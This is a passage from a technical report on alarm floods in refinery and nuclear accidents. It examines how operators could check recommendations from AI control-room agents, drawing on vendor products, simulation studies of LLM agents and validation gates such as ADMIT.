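The operators had much more time afterwards. The naphtha took 28 minutes to overflow into the fuel gas drum and another 11 to reach a furnace, and closing the valve early in that period would have prevented the accident. The operators were still overloaded, because the alarm rate stayed at 48 or more every ten minutes, about the most that two people could handle in the simulator. Even so, a reminder at 17:50 to check the gas plant again might have been more useful than a request for approval at 17:40. Designers of approval systems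 tend to focus on the moment before an action, which in this case was the worst time to ask.

The screens showed evidence that the action had gone wrong. Two instruments indicated a high level in the gas plant's tower 16 minutes before it overflowed. The most frequent alarm of the last 75 minutes was for high flow from the gas plant to the fuel gas drum, the path the naphtha was taking. It sounded 22 times in one minute at 18:30, and CSB found no sign that anyone in the control room acted on it.

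It competed for attention with many alarms. The console received 765 in those 75 minutes, from 203 sources, or about ten a minute. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011), a briefing note for industry, warns that operators facing as few as ten alarms a minute will quickly abandon the alarm list. The console also lacked a display comparing the flow into the tower with the flow out, which might have made the problem obvious. CSB had recommended such displays to BP's Texas City refinery after an overfilled tower there led to an explosion that killed 15 people in 2005.

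Six alarms repeated so often that they made up 47% of the 765. Without them, the rate would still have been about 54 every ten minutes, slightly more than two people could handle. Software that hid the most frequent alarms would also have hidden the best clue. Showing each of those alarms once and keeping it visible would have been safer.

The instruments could have misled an agent, depending on which ones it could read. The fuel gas drum's gauge for water and amine calculates the level from the liquid's weight. Naphtha is about two-thirds as dense as those liquids, so when it filled the measured span, the gauge stopped at 67% and never reached its high-high alarm. An agent relying on that gauge would have wrongly calculated that a third of the span was empty.

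An agent connected to the live control system could have compared this reading with the radar gauge's. But the plant's historical database had stopped receiving the radar readings in August 2021, and nobody had fixed this. An agent that used the database would have had only the wrong gauge's readings, while the operators it was advising could see both gauges.

An agent with access to the incident files might also have recognised the pattern within minutes from an earlier incident. In November 2019 a board operator had opened the same valve for the same reason, and naphtha had overflowed into the same drum. The radar gauge read 100% while the other gauge stuck at about 65%. That time the operators closed the valve before any liquid reached the furnaces. The refinery recorded the odd readings in its investigation but took no action on the overflow, and the company did not communicate the incident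 effectively to board operators.

### What the refinery has changed

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) made seven recommendations. Four went to the refinery's new owner, two to the American Petroleum Institute and one to the International Society of Automation. BP received none because it no longer operates the refinery (CSB, 2024).

The owner was to provide clear authority to stop unsafe work, overfill protection that does not rely solely on people, and guidance on when a situation is becoming too difficult to manage. It was also to improve alarm performance during upsets. The Institute was to write guidance on overflows from fuel gas drums and other pressure vessels. The Society was to set targets for individual alarm floods, including a peak alarm rate.

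The owner has since limited the naphtha valve to 41% open, or about 10,000 barrels a day, down from an estimated 30,000. A new automatic valve drains the fuel gas drum to the flare once the drum's level reaches 5%, and a blank plate closes off the drain to the sewer during normal operation. The new procedure for the crude tower would have required a shutdown, or circulation without fresh feed, before noon on the day of the fire. Most of these changes take decisions away from the operator. The main change that makes checking easier is the alarm for when the drum's two gauges give different readings.

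The refinery's first new alarm policy, in June 2023, still judged alarm floods by the share of the month they took up. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* reports that the company later adopted EEMUA's guidance on upsets and now measures floods daily as well as monthly. The company also reviews every case in which a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes. The Board accepted these changes in December 2024.

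### Milford Haven, 1994: a valve shown open that was shut

On 24 July 1994 an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, by the end of the morning the cracking company on the site had shut down every unit except its catalytic cracker. Pumps there kept sending flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet was shut. The liquid escaped through the relief system into the flare line and overwhelmed a drum not designed for it. About five hours after the trouble began, a pipe at the drum failed, and some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

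Direction risques chimiques' *Explosion et incendies Raffinerie Texaco*, a Belgian government summary, explains that a low-level alarm had caused several valves to close. When the level recovered, one of them stuck closed and kept the outlet shut, although the control room showed the valve as open.

Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, a guide by a former HSE inspector, reports that two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, one every 2.4 seconds. At the 26 seconds per alarm measured in the simulator, they could have dealt with about 51 between them. Alarm priorities helped little because most of the refinery's 2,040 alarms were ranked high priority, including many that were only informative.

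Operators had no time to check a recommendation in those 11 minutes. Although they had five hours in all, their workload left little time earlier either, because alarms had been arriving at a similar rate for hours. Stopping the unit was the practical way to gain time, and HSE lists the attempts to keep it running among the failures. A recommendation to shut down would also have been easier to check than most, because it would have been sound whichever valve had stuck.

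The operators also had poor information. The display showed the wrong valve position, and HSE found that the control-room graphics did not give the necessary overview of the process. An AI agent that relied on the valve signal would have made the same mistake as the operators, and might well have reinforced theirs by appearing to confirm it. An agent could have found the blockage by comparing the liquid entering the vessel with the liquid leaving it, if the plant measured both.

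### Longford and Three Mile Island

Explosions at Esso's gas plant at Longford, Australia, killed two people on 25 September 1998 and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. The case is often cited for a 12-hour shift with 8,500 alarms, but the plant's ordinary load of 300 to 400 a day is more useful to examine. The Energy Institute reports that operators routinely ignored these alarms and suggests that they had little choice. But 400 alarms a day is fewer than three every ten minutes, and at 19 seconds each they would have taken about 9% of one operator's time.

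Longford's operators probably had time to look at most alarms on an ordinary day, but had learned not to. If an AI agent makes many unnecessary recommendations in quiet periods, then by the first alarm flood its operators could already have learned not to check them.

On the day of the accident, the operators' main difficulty was understanding what was happening. The loss of a flow of hot oil had made a heat exchanger extremely cold and brittle, and it broke when operators restarted the flow. Frost was visible on equipment that normally ran hot, but the operators did not know what it meant. An AI that knew how steel behaves in extreme cold could have interpreted the instrument readings correctly. But if it had warned against restarting the flow, operators without that knowledge could not have judged whether the warning was right.

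The Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in March 1979 shows the opposite danger, that people may overrule a correct automatic action. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from a nuclear reactor. A light on the control panel indicated only that the controls had sent the valve a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators concluded from a high water-level reading that the reactor had too much water. They cut back the flow from the pumps, and part of the core melted.

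More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes, but the valve stayed open for over two hours, so lack of time does not explain the whole error. The heat of the pipe beyond the valve was evidence that the valve was open, but it had been leaking before the accident and the operators were used to high readings there. An agent relying on the light and the level reading would probably have agreed with the operators. One that also used pressure and temperature might have recommended leaving the pumps on, but the operators would have had what seemed a good reason to reject its advice.

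### When an instrument misleads both the agent and the operator

Similar instrument problems recur across these accidents:

| Accident | What the control room saw | What was happening | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toledo | Water level steady at 69% | Water was spilling into the naphtha | The level stopped rising while the outlet was still partly closed |
| Toledo | Fuel gas drum 67% full | Naphtha had filled the whole measured span | The radar gauge |
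| Toledo | Fuel gas drum empty | Liquid was escaping at the gauge's own connection | The glass level gauge on the drum |
| Milford Haven | Valve open | Valve shut | Liquid building up in the vessel |
| Three Mile Island | Relief valve closed | Relief valve open | Heat in the pipe beyond the valve |

An operator who checks an agent's advice against the same faulty instrument the agent used will usually find that the advice matches the reading. The operator then becomes more confident in the advice even though the plant is no safer.

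A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let *m* be the share of upsets in which an instrument misleads both the agent and the operator. In the rest, let *a* be the share in which the agent is wrong and *o* the share of those errors that the operator misses. The share of upsets in which a wrong recommendation gets through is

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *a* × *o*

With invented values of 2% for *m*, 5% for *a* and 20% for *o*, the result is about 3.0%, two-thirds of it due to the instruments. Training that made the operator more attentive and halved *o* to 10% would lower the result only to 2.5%. Adding a second gauge that exposed half of the misleading readings would instead lower it to 2.0%. With other values, training could help more than the gauge, but greater attention alone cannot bring the result below *m*.

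A useful second source of evidence should fail for different reasons from the first. At Toledo, two gauges that both weigh the liquid would have made the same error, but a radar gauge did not. The flow through a valve is better evidence than the signal sent to it. A person at the equipment can also help. When the two workers opened a valve at the gauge's connection, the gauge's reading dropped to zero, and a board operator radioed that the level seemed to have fallen. About a minute later, an outside operator reported that it was still high in the glass gauge on the drum. The check was quick and effective, but nobody drew the right conclusion from it in time.

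Recalibration poses a particular risk for agents that learn from past data. At Toledo, an agent trained on years of records would have learned that the overhead drum could safely hold water up to a reading of 100%. The operators had learned this too, but it was no longer true after the refinery changed the instrument. Whenever plants change an instrument, they should therefore update the agent and inform the people who check it.

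### How far accident evidence can be trusted

Accident investigations show how operators can fail in an alarm flood, but not how often they do, because investigators seldom study floods that end well. In July 2022, when the Toledo refinery was starting up after its outage, about 13% of ten-minute periods at the console had more than ten alarms. That is nearly 590 periods over a full month, compared with 99 on the day of the fire, and none led to a comparable disaster. Human Factors 101 notes that a later HSE study found Milford Haven's alarm problems to be widespread in industry. Most plants with those problems did not explode.

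Hindsight makes the right answer look easier to find than it was. Anyone who knows the path the naphtha took will notice the alarm for flow from the gas plant, but the night shift had to pick it out among alarms from 203 sources while the crude tower was losing its cooling. The CSB concludes only that operators might have found the source of the liquid if they had faced fewer alarms. Hindsight can also make it easy to assume that an AI agent would have noticed exactly the readings that turned out to matter.

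The alarm flood was also only one of five contributing causes that CSB named. The others were the lack of effective overfill protection, the failure to shut down, poor policies for abnormal situations and the failure to learn from earlier incidents. Some of these would have caused trouble even without an alarm flood. With fewer alarms, the night shift would still not have known about the meeting whose conclusions nobody passed on.

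The lack of overfill protection is the biggest weakness of Toledo as evidence about operators' attention. The interlock on the naphtha valve, which a design review team may have deleted, could have prevented the overflow regardless of how many alarms were sounding. Toledo is therefore at least as strong an argument for automatic protection as for supporting operators better. HSE drew a similar lesson from Milford Haven, recommending that a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on an operator responding to an alarm. A weaker rule for operators responding to an AI agent would be hard to justify.

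## What AI agents recommend in an upset, and how they go wrong

At least three companies now offer AI agents for control rooms, and the products differ most in what the agent may do without the operator's approval. The vendors have published little about how often their agents are wrong. Two simulation studies from 2026 measured error rates and describe several kinds of error that an operator would have to catch.

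### What vendors offer in 2026

ControlRooms, a company in Austin, Texas, gives its agents the least authority: they only inform or advise, so the operator has to carry out any action. According to Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, the company launched four agents in September 2026. One looks for unusual combinations of readings before any alarm sounds, and another suggests remedies based on the plant's procedures and engineering documents. The other two record operators' observations and draft notes for the next shift.

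In July, Emerson (2026) announced five AI agents for power and water plants, due to launch that autumn. It plans 28 more. During an alarm flood, its Alarm Insight Agent picks out the most critical alarms, summarises them and recommends actions. Its Root Cause Agent compares alarms, trips and equipment conditions to find the cause of a problem. The agents run continuously in the background but act only with human approval.

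An alarm summary is also advice, although nobody has to approve it. If it leaves out the alarm that matters, an operator who relies on it has no reason to look for that alarm. At Toledo, a summary could have left out the high-flow alarm from the gas plant. Operators therefore need a quick way to see what a summary has left out.

Experion Cognition has the widest authority. Honeywell (2026) introduced it in June as a platform that makes "recommendations and automated decisions" and acts on the operator's behalf. In Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user's elbow* (2026), a Honeywell director describes a narrower arrangement, in which the system makes changes that the user has approved. The user can also pause the system, review its next action, and allow or refuse it. But Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) gives an example of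 automatic action, in which the system replaces a drifting sensor's reading with a calculated value.

These descriptions may refer to different actions or settings. A plant that buys such a product should get a list of every action the agent can take and the approval each one needs, because a general assurance that the operator stays in control does not show which actions the agent can take without approval.

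Replacing a sensor reading can remove the evidence an operator needs to check the agent. Suppose an agent at Toledo had wrongly decided that the fuel gas drum's radar gauge was faulty and had replaced its reading with a value calculated from the liquid's weight. The drum's two readings would then have agreed, and both would have been wrong. The screen should therefore show the original reading next to the calculated one.

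Honeywell also limits what its agents can recommend. A small language model turns the plant's written procedures into automated instructions, or questions engineers where no procedure exists. Process experts verify each response before operators can use it. A Honeywell manager told Control Global that the company does not generate responses during operation because AI can be flawed. Checking is easier this way because the operator only has to judge whether the prepared response fits the situation, but the approach helps less in an upset that nobody prepared for.

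General-purpose AI may be coming to the same plants. ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, will use OpenAI's Frontier platform to coordinate AI agents across industrial processes, according to TradeArabia's *ADNOC partners with OpenAI, G42 to advance AI across energy operations* (2026).

### Results from real plants

The most prominent trial was at the petrochemical company Borouge in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), the companies' announcement, describes a proof of concept in live production. It lists the technology's "potential" benefits as up to 20% higher efficiency, 20% less downtime and up to 15% lower operating costs. It does not give how many recommendations the technology made, how many were wrong or how many the operators rejected.

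Other vendors also list successes, which may all be real but can't show how often an operator would need to reject a recommendation. Emerson mentions an agent that found in seconds why a startup sequence had stalled, which might otherwise have taken hours, and another that detected an equipment problem early. ControlRooms claims to be running at more than 30 plants and saving customers tens of millions of dollars. Honeywell reports faster responses to alarms at Chevron and useful early warnings at TotalEnergies.

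Honeywell says its platform made predictions an average of five to ten minutes before alarm incidents in several pilots. Operators who get advice before a flood still have time to check it. The value of these predictions depends on how many false warnings the platform gives, which Honeywell does not report. Suppose a console has one upset a week, and the agent predicts every one but also gives one false warning per 12-hour shift. Only one warning in 15 would then be real, and operators might learn to ignore the warnings, as operators at Longford did with alarms.

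Honeywell also promotes the product as a way to increase "the operator's scope of responsibilities". That could cancel the benefit for checking, because an operator who runs more equipment has less time for each recommendation. Vimal Kapur, the head of Honeywell Technologies, has said that people can no longer keep up with the exceptions that automation leaves to them, and in April he said he expected the company to build systems that are "more augmented and less autonomous" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex*). Augmentation gives an already overloaded operator advice to check, so it helps only if the advice saves more time than it takes to check.

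### How an agent makes one decision

The most detailed public account of an agent in an upset is a study by Alhazmi, a researcher at the chemical company SABIC. It uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that has long been a benchmark for control engineers. The plant has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper (a column that removes light material from the product). It has 41 measurements and 12 valves or other devices to adjust. The plant shuts down automatically if the reactor gets too hot, its pressure reaches 3,000 kilopascals, or the level in any of three vessels goes too high or too low.

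In one scenario, a disturbance changes the composition of a feed. The agent's first decision goes as follows:

1. After 2.9 hours, a reactor-pressure alarm sounds and the software calls the model.
2. The software turns the last four hours of measurements into a summary. It includes the active alarms, the trends, how far each critical variable is from its trip limit, measurements that contradict each other, and a forecast of what will happen if nobody acts.
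3. The model picks a diagnosis from a list of 12, which includes a change in feed composition, a sticking valve, a faulty sensor, "unknown" and "none".
4. The model tries out an action on a simulator. Here it turns on the composition trims, which are ready-made control loops that correct the mix of reactants.
5. A validator checks that the action is on the permitted list, within the limits on size and frequency, and within the total allowed for the run. It then simulates six hours with and without the action, and rejects the action if it would do more harm than waiting.
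6. The software applies the action three minutes after the alarm.

The model later cut production and adjusted the reactor level, and the plant ran for the full 48 hours. The plant tripped after about six hours with basic control alone. An operator would therefore have had about three hours to check the first recommendation between the alarm and the trip.

The agent can change one of nine setpoints within limits, turn on either of two ready-made control components, run one of four prepared procedures, order a shutdown or do nothing. It cannot move valves directly. The software calls the agent when a new alarm sounds, but at most once every 15 minutes and 12 times in a run. It also calls the agent every two hours as a routine check.

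To use the agent's summary, an operator would need to know how the software calculates it. The time left before a trip is the distance to the limit divided by the current rate of change. If the pressure is 2,900 kilopascals and rising by 50 an hour, and the limit is 3,000, the plant has two hours. But if the measured trend is smaller than its margin of error, the software labels the variable "stable". A variable with that label may still be rising too slowly to distinguish from noise.

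A passed simulation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the model and the validator use the same simulator, which is not given the true disturbance. If the simulator is wrong about the plant, both are likely to accept the same bad action, so the two favourable results an operator sees are not independent evidence.

### How often the agents succeeded

Alhazmi tested 13 scenarios. In five, the plant would recover without help, so the agent should have left it alone. In another five, the plant always tripped under basic control. In the last three, the plant stayed safe but could not reach a new product grade. Alhazmi ran each scenario three times with different measurement noise, for 39 runs per configuration. A run succeeded if the plant was still operating within its limits after 48 hours.

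| Configuration | Successful runs, of 39 | Runs with a correct diagnosis at some point | Proposals the validator rejected | Model cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic control | 24 | – | – | – |
| Expert-designed advanced control | 39 | – | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 39 | 33 | 3 | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 | 32 | 10 | $1.31 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 30 | 27 | $0.67 |
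| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 29 | 13 | $0.07 |

All four agent configurations did much better than basic control, but so did a simple rule table that reacted to alarms in fixed ways, such as cutting production when the pressure became critical. The rule table kept the plant within its limits as often as the best agent did. The main agent configuration, Sonnet-5 at high effort, was better at diagnosis. It named the cause at some point in all 15 runs where basic control tripped the plant, while the rule table did so in two. A plant that only needs the right action in situations like these may do just as well with rules, which are easier for an operator to check.

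A perfect score in 39 runs does not prove that failures are very rare. If the runs were independent, an agent that failed 7% of the time would still pass all 39 about one time in 20. The runs were also less varied than their number suggests, because the three versions of each scenario differed only in noise. HSE thinks an operator with exceptional support may fail as rarely as once in a hundred demands, and this experiment is far too small to show whether an agent can match that.

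The other study, *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), tested what agents do once they know which part of the plant has failed. One language-model agent chooses a recovery plan and another turns it into commands or new setpoints. Both use a database that links the plant's equipment, operating states and limits. Ordinary software then simulates the result and checks it. If the proposal fails, the agents get an explanation and try again. If they run out of attempts, a fixed fallback takes over.

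The researchers simulated a small mixing unit with four tanks and a continuously operating reactor with a cooling jacket. They used two small language models and ran each fault ten times:

| Fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit: pump failure, blockage or leak | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Mixing unit: weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Mixing unit: faulty sensor | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
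| Reactor: loss of heat transfer from fouling | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reactor: weakened pump | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 78 of 80 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 64. Because the failure rate depends heavily on the model, plants should measure it again whenever a vendor changes the model. The kinds of error will probably change less than the rates.

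### Wrong diagnoses

Three of the 156 runs with an agent in Alhazmi's study ended in a trip, each through a different mechanism. In one, a change in feed composition upset the plant while production was high, and Sonnet-5 at low effort misdiagnosed the problem as a sticking valve. It turned on the wrong control component and kept correcting setpoints until the stripper overfilled after 11.6 hours. The same model at high effort found the real cause, turned on the composition trims and cut production in stages, and the plant kept running.

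Every action in the failed run had passed the validator. An operator could have caught the mistake only by questioning the diagnosis, for example by comparing the valve's position with the flow through it or by checking the feed's composition.

Checking diagnoses will be harder than the score of 15 out of 15 suggests. Alhazmi counted a run as correct if any of the model's diagnoses matched one of up to two accepted causes. The model's final diagnoses were less accurate. An operator sees the diagnoses one at a time and does not know which to believe. If each diagnosis independently had a 40% chance of being right, a model that made four in a run would name the right cause at least once 87% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴), although most of its diagnoses would be wrong.

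An agent can also recommend a useful action after a wrong diagnosis. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the lowest diagnosis score of the four configurations but no trips, and the rule table succeeded while diagnosing almost nothing. An operator who rejected every recommendation with a doubtful diagnosis would block some useful actions. It is safer to ask whether the action would still be sensible if the diagnosis were wrong. A cut in production often would be, but a series of setpoint changes for one particular fault might not.

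Vyas and colleagues found a related error in planning. When a sensor on the mixing unit failed, GPT-4o-mini often planned to send the liquid through a bypass although the normal path still worked. It then operated the right equipment for that plan, so an operator who checked only whether the commands matched the plan would have found nothing wrong.

### Unnecessary and extra actions

Agents also acted when they should have waited. Across the four configurations, the plant needed no help in 60 runs, but the agent intervened in 42 of them. Only one of the 42 interventions did serious harm. Alhazmi reports that in that run, the reactor pressure was normal and nothing was approaching a limit when GLM-5.2 diagnosed several faults at once. The agent turned on both control components, cut production and moved setpoints until the stripper ran empty, which tripped the plant after 16.5 hours.

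An operator who approved all 42 needless interventions would have seen 41 of them turn out fine, and could wrongly conclude that approving unnecessary actions is harmless. The one dangerous case looked much like the others at the start. The best defence is to ask what will happen if nobody acts, which takes little time. The agent's summary already contains this forecast, and the request for approval should show it prominently.

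Even when action was needed, the main configuration was more cautious than the expert-designed control. It kept the peak pressure slightly lower but used about 19% less of one reactant feed. That is reasonable in an emergency, but it gives an operator who is being pushed to maintain production a reason to override safe advice.

A subtler error is adding a wrong action to the correct ones. When a pump on the mixing unit weakened, GPT-4o-mini switched on every required device, but it often switched on the weakened pump too. Of its 184 activations for this fault, 71 were wrong. Neither model left out a required device for any fault on the mixing unit.

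Operators could easily miss a step that doesn't belong when the recommendation also includes every correct step. Someone who knows the right response will naturally look for its steps and find them all, so they also have to check for extra ones. A screen could help by marking each device whose state would change, especially any with a known fault.

### Errors that develop over several steps

Before the third trip in Alhazmi's study, GLM-5.2 correctly diagnosed a change in feed composition and turned on the composition trims. It then switched its diagnosis to a loss of feed, which had not happened, and the setpoint changes that followed overfilled the stripper.

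In this run and the one where the stripper ran empty, each action was acceptable by itself, but together the actions tripped the plant. The validator checked each action separately, simulating a fixed period from the plant's current condition. It did not check whether the whole series was making things worse, and its simulator could forecast a safe result because it did not include the real disturbance.

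An operator who approves requests one by one can make the same mistake, especially in a flood. The agent waits at least 15 minutes between calls. At 25 alarms every ten minutes, the operator would have about 37 other alarms to handle before the next request arrived, and could easily forget what the previous request was meant to achieve. Each request should show the agent's earlier actions, with their expected and actual effects, and make any change of diagnosis obvious. The software already gives the model much of this history, so showing it to the operator should not be difficult.

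When an operator rejects a bad proposal, the agent's next one may be no better. When the reactor's cooling valve stuck nearly closed, GPT-4.1-mini usually needed about two corrections but always found a safe answer. GPT-4o-mini failed in six of ten runs and never succeeded in a run where it needed correction. Vyas and colleagues conclude that feedback can fix occasional slips but not a consistent error in reasoning. If an agent's second proposal has the same flaw as its first, the operator should stop asking it and get help elsewhere, because each further attempt takes time the operator may not have.

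### Problems the agent never mentions

Some errors produce no recommendation, so checking recommendations cannot catch them. One of Alhazmi's scenarios changed the target for the product's composition from 54% to 40%. Basic control could not reach the new target, but Sonnet-5 at high effort did nothing in all three runs, and the product ended up 13.6 percentage points off target.

The software's summary gave the model both the target and the measured value. It did not state the difference between them, although it did so for safety limits. When Alhazmi added the difference, the model corrected the problem in all three runs and came within 0.2 points of the target. A small change in how the software presented the data mattered more here than the model's ability to reason.

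The missed problem affected only product quality, but a safety problem could go unmentioned in the same way if the summary omits or obscures the relevant reading. The risk is higher during an alarm flood because the software also shortens the summary according to fixed priorities. Operators should therefore not assume that nothing is wrong because the agent has not reported a problem. They still need to watch a few critical variables themselves, which leaves less time to check recommendations.

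### What the validator contributed

To test whether the agent's good results depended on the validator blocking bad proposals, Alhazmi repeated the 39 runs of the main configuration, first without the validator's simulation and then without the validator altogether. The plant stayed within its limits every time. In the original runs, the simulation had never rejected anything, and the simpler checks had rejected three proposals that were at or barely beyond a limit. Without the validator, the software applied those three proposals unchanged, and the outcomes were the same.

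This is good evidence that the main configuration made sound decisions by itself, but it does not show that plants can do without a validator. Alhazmi removed the validator only from the configuration that made the fewest serious mistakes, and runs without such mistakes cannot test whether a validator is useful. The validator rejected 27 proposals from GLM-5.2, and the experiment does not show what would have happened if they had been carried out. The list of permitted actions also stayed in force, so the model still could not move a valve directly.

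The validator prevented none of the three trips. When operators see only recommendations that have passed such software, the remaining errors will probably look reasonable, because the software has already removed the obvious ones.

### How far the simulations apply to a real plant

Faulty sensors were the most damaging problem in several of the accidents, but neither simulation study shows how often an agent would rely on a faulty gauge, such as the one that stopped at 67% at Toledo. Alhazmi included no faulty sensors, and the simulated trips responded to the plant's true condition rather than to its instrument readings. Vyas and colleagues included a sensor fault but told the agents about it.

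Alhazmi's agent also had the right tools. Turning on the two ready-made control components was enough to prevent the trips, which is why the rule table did so well. A harder test would include faults for which nobody has prepared a response. Vyas and colleagues' simulator is similarly limited, because it can only test a proposal against faults that engineers have already modelled.

Both studies treated keeping the plant running as success. Alhazmi counted an orderly shutdown as a failure, and shutting down was never the right answer in its scenarios because the expert-designed control could keep the plant running in all of them. Shutting down was the right answer at Toledo and Milford Haven. An agent could therefore score perfectly on this benchmark and still recommend keeping a plant running for too long. Operators with production targets may be least inclined to question that error.

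Alhazmi did not compare the agent with human operators either. The results cannot show whether operators checking the recommendations would have prevented the three trips, or whether they would also have rejected some good recommendations.

Speed is another difference. The agents of Vyas and colleagues averaged about 30 to 55 seconds per run, including the simulation, and Alhazmi assumed a three-minute delay between a decision and its effect. That was fast enough for a plant that took hours to trip. At Toledo, a recommendation delayed by three minutes would have come too late to influence the decision to open the naphtha valve. But an agent called every 15 minutes could have looked again 15 minutes before the gas plant's tower overflowed.

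## Software checks before a recommendation reaches the operator

Software can reject some bad recommendations before an operator has to read them. Alhazmi's main agent did as well without a validator as with one, but weaker agents may need one. Each bad recommendation the software stops also leaves the operator more time to check the rest. The time saved depends on which errors the software can recognise.

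### Stored rules and simulations

Some checks only compare a proposal with stored facts about the plant. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, call these checks symbolic. The software looks up whether the named equipment exists, whether the plant can move from its present state to the proposed one, and whether the commands fit that state. This takes almost no time, but it ignores how the process behaves. For example, a temperature setpoint can be within its permitted range but unreachable because cooling is already at its maximum. To catch that, the software has to simulate the action, which is much slower.

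ADMIT (Admissible Decisions for Machine Interventions) combines both kinds of check. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026, *ADMITBench*) designed it to judge the proposed action separately from the diagnosis, because an agent can identify the right fault and still recommend the wrong response. The agent submits a structured record of the action, the evidence for it, the checks made, the hazard, and how to reverse the action. The record goes through five gates, T0 to T4, and failing any one of them rules out the action. Asking someone to verify a reading, holding, and escalating all count as valid actions, so an agent with poor evidence can still recommend something acceptable.

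### One setpoint change through the gates

In one fault simulated in *OperAItor*, the column's reflux drum leaks. An agent with no validator lowered the drum's level setpoint, so the controller drew more product from a drum that was already losing liquid. The plant tripped about 13 minutes after the leak began; with no agent, it would have run for about 36 minutes. ADMIT did not screen this setpoint change, but its rules indicate how each gate would probably have treated it.

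The software first checks that the setpoint is in the permitted range of 16 to 40 kilomoles of liquid. The plant trips at about 10.6, so every permitted setpoint looks safe.

The **T0** gate rejects any record that has missing fields or refers to things that don't exist, but it passes a bad recommendation if the record is complete and its references are valid.

**T1 checks the evidence.** The software keeps a ledger of measurements, trends, alarms and pump states, and the agent must cite entries from it. The agent's own diagnosis does not count as evidence. T1 would reject an invented reading, but this proposal passes because the drum's falling level is in the ledger. T1 cannot check whether a gauge is right, so it would have accepted the false 67% reading at Toledo, which would have been in the ledger.

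**T2** checks whether the record names the right hazard. The danger here is that the drum will run empty, so a record that mentions only product purity fails. A record can pass even if the recommended action would make the hazard worse.

**T3, authority and procedure.** Before a setpoint change, the control loop must be in automatic and someone must have verified its measurement. The rules allow such changes during an upset but not after a trip. An agent with supervised authority can propose a setpoint change for approval, but a purely advisory agent cannot issue an executable one. A plant can narrow the agent's authority during an upset, but the agent cannot widen it by arguing that the situation calls for more. The drum proposal passes if the agent has supervised authority and its record lists the required steps.

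**T4** checks the consequences of the action by simulating the plant for 30 minutes with and without it. The software rejects the action if the plant would cross a trip limit, or if the action would bring the plant closer to a trip than waiting would by more than a fifth of the normal safety margin. For example, the column normally runs at 1.0 bar and trips at 1.35 bar, a margin of 0.35 bar. If pressure is the variable closest to its limit, T4 rejects an action that would bring it more than 0.07 bar closer to the trip than waiting would.

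T4 would reject the drum proposal, but only if the simulator includes the leak. Without the leak, the simulated level would settle at the new setpoint, and a small reduction would pass all five gates.

The 30-minute limit can also cause a simulation to miss a later trip. A simulation of waiting that started two minutes after the leak would end four minutes before the trip, so doing nothing would also appear to avoid it. The operator needs to know how far ahead the forecast extends.

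Passing the gates means only that a record meets the rules written for one plant. Misra and colleagues warn that incomplete procedures or incorrect limits in those rules can produce misleading verdicts. They have written rules for only two example plants. OperAItor reports an offline test in which an agent made deliberately inadmissible proposals. The gates blocked the agent in 12 of 20 cases: four at T0, six at T1 and two at T3.

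### Five ways of validating in OperAItor

Vyas and Mercangöz, at Imperial College London, built *OperAItor* to compare validators on the same faults. The simulated plant has a reactor that turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen, and a distillation column that separates the liquid. It has eight control loops, five pumps with spares, and 11 protective interlocks, six of which stop the plant.

Ten of the 20 scenarios involve a single fault, and the other ten combine two or three. The agent can change setpoints or the feed rate, start a spare pump, operate some emergency equipment, or do nothing. It gets up to four attempts to propose an acceptable action, and the software carries out accepted actions without asking an operator.

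The researchers compared five arrangements:

- **No validation:** the software carries out the first proposal that the controls can execute.
- **Language-model judge:** a second call to the same model reviews the proposal.
- **Simulation:** the software simulates 30 minutes and looks for a full recovery, or failing that, for the action that most improves on waiting.
- **Fixed rules:** ADMIT's gates T0 to T3.
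- **Fixed rules and simulation:** ADMIT's gates T0 to T4.

Without an agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios stopped the plant. The table gives the number of stops with one:

| Model | No validation | Judge | Simulation | T0–T3 | T0–T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
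| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

In the first row, the agent could act every five minutes while the fault lasted. In the other rows, it made one decision per fault, and another only after a new top-priority alarm or pump failure.

With one decision per fault, the three stronger models had five to eight stops with validation and seven without it. Most of the reduction from the 18 stops without an agent therefore came from adding the agent. Validation helped GPT-5 nano more when the model acted repeatedly, perhaps because it then had more chances to do harm. The two set-ups also used different methods of diagnosis and feedback, so the comparison doesn't establish the reason.

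Llama 3.2 3B, the weakest model, improved most with fixed rules, from 13 stops to seven. Rejecting bad actions can't explain all of this improvement. When a single pump failed, the model did nothing without validation, but with fixed rules it started the spare within two and a half minutes. A filter can only block actions, so the structured record, the feedback after rejections or the different planning stage probably prompted the model to act.

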